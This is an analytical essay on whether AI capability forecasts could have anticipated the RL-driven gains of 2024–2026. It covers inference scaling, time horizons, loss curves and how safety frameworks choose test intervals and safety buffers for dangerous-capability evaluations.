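Ord made the same point in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Early increases in RL compute added little to the total cost of training because pretraining cost so much more. The table shows how total training compute changes each time a developer multiplies RL compute by ten.

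| RL compute relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

The timing of this argument has proved fairly accurate. Epoch AI expected RL to catch up by 2026, and xAI and Cursor appear to have reached that point by then. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were probably close to it.

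Epoch AI also warned that progress might slow afterwards, but at Anthropic it sped up, and METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain why. Epoch AI had allowed for this, noting that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the earlier gains. Pretraining also started to contribute again. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. It says OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. The catch-up argument is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast RL compute can grow, but it predicts model improvement poorly.

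A developer can make its final training run larger without adding chips by shifting compute from experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If that share were 10%, the final run could in principle be several times larger. The same chips would also do more arithmetic, since they are idle more often during experiments. But fewer experiments would mean fewer new algorithms, and the developer could make such a shift only once.

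Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the best-funded developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so their compute can grow faster than the total. Within a few years, that growth may depend much more on how many chips the industry can make.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

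Ord considers RL an inefficient use of compute, however much is available. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives one of his reasons, which concerns information.

In pretraining, the model finds out the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token out of about 65,000 takes 16 bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Late in pretraining the model can already guess most tokens fairly well, so Ord estimates that each one supplies only about 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result supplies on average

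H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10% and 0.08 when p is 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per attempt, the gap is about 3 million. Ord's own range for the loss of efficiency is 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the loss grows as developers train on longer tasks.

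These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less in both kinds of training. Ord also points out that partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt, and that some bits are worth more than others. Learning whether a proof works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty web comment. If the model only has to choose among things it can already do, ten bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a thousand. Choosing among existing abilities would help explain how RL achieves so much with so little information, and it fits the experiments in which RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

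Ord's best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills in depth but adds less breadth than pretraining did, so developers will be surprised less often by abilities they didn't train for. The evidence is mixed, though, since training on mathematics raised some of Qwen's and Gemma's scores in other fields and lowered others.

### The exchange rate between training and use

Ord's other argument compares OpenAI's two charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, the computation a finished model spends on a task, took the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, compared with 33% to 66% for the same increase in RL compute. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases:

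RL factor = (inference factor)^2

Tenfold more RL therefore improves performance about as much as threefold more inference. Later models roughly fit this: o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which was trained with ten times as much RL. Other researchers estimated that a thousandfold increase in inference is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By Ord's rule, matching that step with RL alone would take a millionfold increase. Ord thought RL had already grown about that much by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. He thought a second millionfold increase was out of reach.

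Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too limited for this. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the budget, and algorithms and tasks have probably improved much since. The reply cites a comparison in which one recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3.

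That objection is stronger than it may look, because the compute needed for a given gain depends exponentially on the slope:

compute factor = 10^(gain / slope)

The slope is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. If the slope doubles, the increase in compute needed for a given gain falls to its square root, so a factor of 10,000 becomes 100 and a factor of a million becomes 1,000. Ord's conclusion that gains from RL were nearly exhausted therefore depends on a slope read from an unlabeled chart of a 2024 model.

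The exchange rate also applies only to tasks that a model can solve by thinking for longer. Epoch AI notes that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference.

Developers can also turn inference into training data. They let a strong model reason at length, keep the attempts that succeed, and train another model to imitate them. The second model gets a signal from every token instead of one bit per attempt, and may reach the same answer with much less computation. Microsoft's and Nvidia's models show that this works between models, so forecasters may see the gains from one expensive RL run turn up later in cheaper models that had hardly any RL of their own. It is less clear how much a developer can improve its own best model this way, because the supply of problems with checkable answers is limited and the successful attempts contain only what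 the model could already produce.

### Whether the gains are affordable

If RL works mainly by making models think longer, a new ability might cost so much per use that few people could afford it. Ord argues that the cost of AI agents at their peak performance may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do, which would make them less competitive with human workers over time.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* (2026), an analysis from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reaches the opposite conclusion from METR's data. It divides the cost of a successful AI attempt by a person's pay for the same task. For tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, recent models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this ratio has not risen as the horizons grew. The analysis then counts a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of human pay.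 With that fraction set at values from 1/4 down to 1/32, the time horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months.

The disagreement arises largely because Ord calculated the hourly cost by dividing the largest budget allowed per task by the model's time horizon. That budget has to cover the longest tasks the model ever completes, which are much longer than the horizon, so the result is too high. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method, a horizon in that range requires a budget of more than $10. The Redwood figures are also biased, because they are based mostly on successes, and models may succeed more often on cheaper tasks. Including failures raised the ratio for some models but did not produce an upward trend.

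Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that a model usually uses more tokens on a ten-hour task than on a one-hour task, just as a person would need more hours. So higher spending buys extra ability only if the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. According to the essay, most progress in 2025 probably came from models completing larger tasks at about the same fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

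Low cost makes early warning harder because users can afford to add more compute. When an agent costs 3% as much as a person, a user could multiply spending by 33, or about five doublings, before the two cost the same, and an attacker might spend even more. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability also falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Part of that trend may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in practice. Even so, a safety team can't count on a high price to contain a dangerous ability for long.

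### Scores that depend on the inference budget

RL tends to lengthen a model's reasoning, so the gain from training and the gain from thinking longer are hard to separate. In one comparison by Ord, a reasoning model could use about 30 times as many tokens as its base model. When both used the same number of tokens, it was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from the extra tokens. A forecaster who plotted scores against RL compute at a fixed token limit would have missed most of that advantage.

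The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the token limit affects current agents' performance. In March 2026, AISI reported that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the tokens an agent could use. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July, reports results from raising the limit on several benchmarks. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when agents had 10 million tokens or more. No model finished the 32-step network attack described earlier with a limit below 30 million tokens.

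The effect on time horizons was larger still. At 80% reliability, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and of about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off attempts at the tasks that would show the longest horizons.

Extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. A safety team may therefore need very large compute budgets for cyber tests and much smaller ones for questions with no feedback.

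### Models that improve beyond their training budget

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two cases that can look the same on a rising curve. If a model never uses more than 100,000 tokens on a task during RL, its performance in use might stop improving at about 100,000 tokens, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

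Tillman defines extrapolation using a percentile because a single very long training task would distort a definition based on the maximum. Let N be the compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less. A model extrapolates if it keeps improving when it uses more than N on a task.

Two numbers describe how well it does so. The extrapolation ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. If the gains end at 20 times N, the ceiling is 20. The extrapolation slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend would predict. If f is a curve fitted to scores at budgets below N, the slope p at a larger budget x is the number that satisfies

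actual score = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 50% at N = 100,000 tokens and had been gaining five points per doubling. At 800,000 tokens, three doublings later, it would score 65% if that trend continued. If it scores 59% instead, it has gained 9 of the expected 15 points, so its slope is 0.6. A slope of 1 would mean that training length made no difference, and a slope of 0 would mean that the extra tokens didn't improve the score.

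A test with a fixed budget cannot distinguish these models. In the following example, both score 50% at the training budget, but only one keeps improving beyond it, with a slope of 0.6 at every larger budget.

| Tokens per task | Model that stops at N | Model that extrapolates |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 800,000 | 50% | 59% |
| 1 million | 50% | 60% |
| 10 million | 50% | 70% |

If the danger level is 60%, a test at 100,000 tokens is accurate for the first model but badly underestimates the other, which crosses that level when someone uses ten times as many tokens. This requires no further training and no new model, so tests scheduled around model releases would miss the change.

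Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 stopped improving at their training budgets and that developers began to master extrapolation beyond them only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. *e3* (2025) supports the first claim, finding that most reasoning models of that time did not improve beyond the token budget used in training. The paper also describes how to change that by training a model to explore, which means trying an approach, checking it, and testing other ideas before settling on an answer.

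There is strong evidence that current models gain from budgets far above the usual ones. The evidence that they extrapolate in Tillman's sense is weaker, because outsiders don't know N. AISI's 50-million-token attempts may lie within the range of training. They cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a developer could make 16 of them for under $1,000. That is well below the $2,400 developers spend on compute for each training task, according to the estimate Barber and Denain quote. AISI also cites a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a software program, which would take an engineer weeks. At the same prices, 16 attempts of that length would cost between $3,200 and $19,200. Developers are less likely to have trained much at that length, so this case is better evidence of extrapolation.

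MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. In every release period it examined, scores eventually stopped rising with more tokens, and the gain per token showed no consistent trend. But the largest token budget that still improved scores kept growing from one period to the next. These results are equally compatible with extrapolation, since Tillman's ceiling can be finite, and with developers training on longer tasks. MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to make up the difference, so more inference can replace only some of the training.

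### Choosing a budget for the test

For a safety team, where the curve stops rising matters more than the cause. A score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A common remedy is to raise the budget until the score levels off, but METR (2026) notes that this does not work if the score never levels off. Teams can instead report the gain from further spending along with the score. They can also report the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money, although this has no finite value if the agent outperforms people at every budget. Scores read off the early part of a long run may not match those from low-budget runs, because an agent working to a one-week limit may start differently from one working to a one-hour limit.

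A fixed token budget distorts measured growth as well as measured capability, because newer models gain more from extra compute. For models released in the year before AISI's July study, cyber time horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same factor applied to AISI's earlier estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

The gap between two hours and 14 hours is 2.8 doublings. At the slower pace, a team that tests with 2.5 million tokens would see a given horizon 13 months later than a team that tests with 50 million. At the faster pace, the delay is about eight months. Both delays are longer than the seven months that protections took in the earlier example, and the larger test costs at most $60 an attempt.

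## Would forecasts have caught the gains of 2024 to 2026?

A larger test budget shows more of what a model can already do, but a developer that needs months to prepare has to know earlier. We can check whether forecasts would have given enough warning over the last two years. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, early versions of its first reasoning model, and benchmark scores began to rise much faster. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could have extrapolated from the fall in pretraining loss or the rise in benchmark scores. Both methods would have failed to predict the faster gains, but forecasts based on scores could have become accurate again within about half a year.

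### What the loss missed

Developers used to keep their models' losses secret. Pachocki published OpenAI's on November 22, 2026, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's on December 4. Kaplan's charts also include scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The changes below come from figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the charts.

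| Change of model | Fall in loss | Rise in AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.000 | 15.5 |
| o1 to o3 | 0.002 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.000 | 10.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 0.011 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 to an internal model of November 2026 | 0.012 | 6.9 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only changes within one company are comparable.

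GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. At that rate, o3 should have beaten GPT-4o by less than one point, but it scored 22 points higher. A forecaster who ranked the models by loss would also have put GPT-4.5 (0.876) ahead of o3 (0.902), although o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5 in eight months.

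The failure occurs because developers measure the loss of the base model before RL begins, so RL cannot change it. The loss also does not reflect the benefit of thinking before answering. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

Outsiders could not have used this method in 2024 anyway, because they had no loss figures and did not know which models shared a base. OpenAI kept its models' lineage secret, so AI Futures had to guess at it in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*.

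Loss was more informative about Anthropic's models of 2026. Among the seven for which 机器之心 gives both figures, a lower loss went with a higher AECI score with one exception, an internal model from August. The ratio of score gain to fall in loss between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 would have predicted a score of 184.6 for the November model, which scored 186.3. But the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 brought almost the same gain as the next step, with less than a fifth of the fall in loss. The ratio seems usable only while the rest of the training process changes little, and a forecaster can't tell from the loss whether the rest of the process has changed.

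### The break in the loss in 2026

The loss had failed to reflect an earlier large gain in capability, but from February 2026 OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast as before, according to the estimate by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham given earlier. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the multiple could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Yet neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time.

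Researchers at METR have suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis. Models may differ both in the quality of their base model and in how effectively they turn additional output tokens into better answers. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI may have improved mainly in its use of tokens, which raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. In 2026, a larger share of its progress may have come from improving the base model. Total progress could then have been fairly steady even though the loss stayed flat at first and then fell.

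The size of the break is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o used a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary than the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected loss would have jumped upwards in 2024 and hidden some of the progress up to then. That would make the old trend look too flat and the acceleration too large. The 2024 change could not have produced the 2026 drop, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

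The test set is another weakness, because it comes from OpenAI's own code and, as OpenAI concedes, is small. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's was still declining overall. A similar change at a second company makes it less likely that the pattern is purely an artifact.

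A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The published figures fit this account. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

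A forecast depends heavily on whether gw is right. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761 in November 2026, an average fall of 0.04 a year. That average is the better guide to the future if the recent speed was a catch-up, but METR's 0.156 a year is better if it was a lasting change. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news, and OpenAI already has an internal model at 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in a little over nine months at the slower rate and in two and a half months at the faster one, which is far less than the seven months that protections took in the earlier example.

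Even if a forecast correctly predicted when the loss would reach 0.70, a safety team still wouldn't know what to test. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Extending the capability index

Forecasters could instead ignore the causes and extrapolate the scores. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year among reasoning models. Extending the non-reasoning trend gives a score of 134.3 for mid-December 2024, with a 90% prediction interval from 129.0 to 139.2. The full o1, which OpenAI released that month, scored 142.7, above the interval. But o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out in September, scored 135.8 and 136.6, still inside the interval. A forecaster who waited for a score outside the interval would have noticed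 the change in trend three months after the first reasoning models came out.

This comparison overstates how well a forecaster would have done, because Epoch AI fitted the older line with models released as late as February 2025. A fairer test uses only the record-setting models known at each date. The next table shows the results of fitting a straight line to their ECI scores and extending it to June 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5.

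| Date of forecast | Models in the fit | Forecast for June 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4 and the four record-setters after it | 133.2 | −29.3 |
| December 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 176.5 | +14.0 |
| March 2025 | The same two and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.6 | +0.1 |
| April 2025 | The same three and o3 | 164.5 | +2.0 |

In June 2024 the trend line was rising by only 2.3 points a year and gave no sign of the gains to come. Six months later, two reasoning models were enough to show that the trend had changed, but not how fast the new one was rising. By the end of March 2025, six and a half months after o1-preview, a third model had brought the forecast close to what later happened, and that forecast would have stayed accurate for more than a year.

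The near-perfect result for March was partly luck. The 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0, and if the true value had been 133.0, the same method would have given 171.1 for June 2026. The scores are also Epoch AI's September 2026 values, which use results that nobody had in March 2025. Most importantly, the forecaster had to choose to exclude every model before o1-mini. Someone who kept the older models in the fit would have taken much longer to catch up.

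In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each of four capability measures, predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly on their errors up to six months ahead. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But before September 2024, a forecaster had no reason to draw a second line. Several curves that simply bend upwards did almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress had moved to a new steady rate or was still accelerating.

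The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is the set of programming tasks mentioned earlier that showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the tasks' tight limits are unlike what developers had been training for, but also notes that only about a year of scores predates the reasoning models, too few to detect an acceleration reliably. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and RL works best. A safety team interested in biology could not have assumed that scores on its own tests would accelerate by the same amount.

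Fitted break dates are imprecise as well. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI sped up by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so a forecaster who took the date literally would have looked for the cause in the wrong models.

One way to limit the damage is to forecast in two steps. Pimpale and colleagues compared methods that predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date with methods that first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it to a benchmark score. A break in the trend like that of 2024 makes the prediction of general ability inaccurate, but the conversion may still hold. If it does, the forecaster can enter the new model's measured ability and update the forecasts for many benchmarks at once.

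### One industry trend or several

A trend for the whole industry can also obscure when a particular company changes pace. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's rather than the whole industry's. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two.

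Epoch AI's scores are roughly consistent with this. The best ECI score of an Anthropic model rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The industry as a whole gained a steady 14 points a year, so a forecaster who looked at that trend would have seen nothing unusual in late 2025.

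nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the same jump from large-scale reasoning RL, arriving a year later. METR, as described earlier, tentatively attributes most of it to AI systems helping with the research. These explanations lead to different forecasts. A developer that adopts a new training method once should settle at a new steady rate, as OpenAI seems to have done. If AI is doing more of the research, each better model could raise the rate again. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together, so access to internal data does not resolve the disagreement yet.

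A single model can also depart from a trend. Anthropic fitted a trend line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, scored only one point above the line. According to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic credits the jump to advances that human researchers made without significant help from AI, and keeps the details secret. Outsiders therefore couldn't know whether the next model would start from the higher level or return to the line.

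### Time horizons

Forecasts of task length made a similar error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and estimated that it was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026.

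Assuming a doubling time of seven months, a forecaster in March 2025 would have expected time horizons of about seven hours by November 2026 and 27 hours only in December 2027, which was 13 months too late. Epoch AI found that the growth of time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to five months. A forecaster who recognized this first acceleration would have expected 16 hours by November 2026 and 27 hours in March 2027, reducing the delay to four months. The comparison is approximate because METR measured the latest horizons on new and harder tasks.

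In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human working times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide all of them by 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of growth.

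For early warning, the uncertainty in the level matters as much as the trend. A team may know the doubling time quite accurately and still be four months wrong about when a model can complete a dangerous task of a given length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would also affect the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the estimated horizons of the newest models are too low.

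Time horizons and the ECI both show an acceleration in 2024, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the kinds of task that developers were training for. The spacing of ECI points also depends on the statistical model behind the index, much as the spacing of IQ points does, so a steady gain of fourteen points a year may not correspond to a steady gain in anything a safety team cares about.

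### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

A forecaster can also estimate how good a model with a given amount of pretraining could become if its developer did the rest of the training well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this using thousands of evaluation results. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates a high percentile of the scores, which only a few models exceed. The resulting boundary follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute.

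The researchers fitted the boundary to earlier generations of models and checked it against later ones. On most tasks, it stayed about the same. In mathematical reasoning, it kept rising, so newer models scored above the older boundary at the same pretraining compute.

The method failed in mathematics, where a forecast of RL gains was most needed because developers had applied RL most heavily there. o1 shows why, since OpenAI reportedly built it on GPT-4o's base model and so with the same pretraining compute. The boundary could have predicted o1's score only if earlier developers had already found post-training methods as good as OpenAI's.

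The boundary is still useful for monitoring. Where it has been stable for several generations, a score far above it is a sign that someone has found a better way to train and that old forecasts for the task need replacing. But this sign appears only when the new model is tested, so a team that wants it as early as possible would have to test unfinished models.

### The forecast that OpenAI could have made

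Judging by the record, only extending a curve of scores against RL compute might have given warning of the jump. OpenAI published such a curve with o1-preview in September 2024, so it presumably had the early part before the release. Ord reads the chart as showing that accuracy on AIME rose by about 16.5 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

The later chart, which includes o3, starts at 26% and covers four tenfold increases. A line with the earlier slope would end at 92%, about four points above o3's score of about 88%. The index based on pretraining loss would have predicted almost no change over the same range. OpenAI released o3 seven months after publishing the first chart, which is about as long as the protections took in the earlier example.

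This reconstruction makes forecasting look easier than it was, because it concerns a mathematics exam rather than a dangerous ability, takes its starting point from the later chart, and assumes that the forecaster knew how much more compute OpenAI would use. Outsiders did not know this, since the first chart had no numbers on its compute axis. In September 2024 they could have concluded that more RL would bring large gains, but not how large the gains would be or when they would come.

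For a proper test, a developer would have to write and date a forecast before the run, stating the planned RL compute and the expected score, and then publish it with the result. None of the OpenAI and Meta announcements discussed earlier includes such a forecast. If OpenAI did use its curve to predict o3's performance, it has the evidence to show how accurate the prediction was.

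## How should an early-warning scheme use an uncertain forecast?

A developer running an early-warning scheme has to decide when to test next, and that depends largely on how wrong its forecast could be. It can decide this without knowing exactly what its next model will score. Safety frameworks used to set the interval between tests as a multiple of compute. Newer frameworks leave more to judgment, and few require a written forecast.

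### What the rules require

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that in each one the developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, and sets out how and when it will test for them.

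The table compares three companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Framework | Forecast | Safety buffer | Re-test after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For one threshold, on automated AI research | No fixed margin | New risk analysis if a model is significantly more capable |
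| OpenAI, April 2025 | None required | No fixed margin | If an update brings an unexpectedly large gain |
| Google, 2026 | Implied by its alert thresholds | Yes, through the same thresholds | When a post-training run finishes |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Estimated dates for reaching the next level of risk | Yes, a safety margin | At trigger points the developer chooses |

The EU code goes furthest in addressing uncertain forecasts. Developers that sign it may give their estimated dates as a range or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Their safety margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment. The trigger points for testing can be amounts of time, training compute or inference compute, so two developers could test at very different intervals and both comply.

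Earlier company frameworks were more exact about when to test. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same ability with its older methods, so it counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's trigger from October 2024 was a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

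Anthropic had also promised a buffer of six times effective compute between a model that passed its tests and a dangerous one. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, because it could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

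A sixfold increase in compute is 2.6 doublings. If the danger level on some test is 0.60, the alert should come at a score of 0.50 if each doubling adds 0.04, or at 0.44 if each adds 0.06. A developer that doesn't know the gain per doubling can't convert a promise about compute into an alert score.

The current policy has no such multiple. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. But the policy does include a forecast in its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall capabilities, if automated research is a plausible cause and seems likely to speed progress up further. The baseline is the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If effective compute normally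 grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy in November. In an amended stock-market filing on November 10, the company attributed the decision to its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than to what it had observed in current models. METR's estimate of the speedup was too uncertain to settle whether the rate had doubled. Because the policy's wording did not require an observed doubling, the company did not have to wait for more data.

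Laws that rely on the size of a training run have a different weakness, because a regulator who knows the pretraining compute can estimate roughly what a base model will do but learns much less about the model after RL. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws in several countries largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the way to get more capable models, just as companies are turning to other methods.

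### Calculating when to test again

Let S be the latest score on a dangerous-capability test, D the danger level, b the gain from each doubling of RL compute, and J any sudden gain from a change of recipe. The model reaches the danger level when its compute has grown by a factor of

m = 2^((D − S − J) / b)

Suppose the danger level is 0.60 and the last test gave 0.50. In the second half of the table, the developer also makes a change that adds 0.09, the same amount the precision fix described earlier added to the fitted ceiling.

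| Gain per doubling | Sudden gain | Expected score at 4 times the compute | Danger level reached at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | None | 0.58 | 5.7 times |
| 0.06 | None | 0.62 | 3.2 times |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.2 times |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 1.1 times |

Testing after every fourfold increase in compute works only in the first case. The difference between 0.04 and 0.06 is well within the errors of the forecasts described earlier, so a cautious developer would test before using 3.2 times the compute. After the recipe change, it would have to test almost immediately.

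In principle, a rule based on effective compute also covers recipe changes. At 0.04 per doubling of compute, a gain of 0.09 is equivalent to 2.25 doublings, or 4.8 times the compute, which would trigger a rule set at a fourfold increase. At 0.06 per doubling, the same gain is equivalent to only 2.8 times the compute and would not trigger it. But the developer has to measure a recipe change to learn its compute equivalent, so the rule can't be used to decide when to make that first measurement.

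The latest score is uncertain as well. If the test has a standard error of 0.02, a model that scores 0.50 could plausibly have a true score of 0.54. If the score rises by 0.06 per doubling of compute, the model would then be one doubling from the danger threshold instead of 1.7.

These calculations show when the developer has to test, but protections must be ready by the time the model crosses the line. If they take seven months to build, the safety buffer has to cover everything that could happen in that time. The next table adds up the allowances at 0.06 per doubling, with RL compute doubling either every six months (about the long-run pace Epoch AI expected after the catch-up) or every month.

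| Allowance | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months of added compute | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| One recipe change | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Two standard errors | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total buffer | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Score that should start the work | 0.40 | 0.05 |

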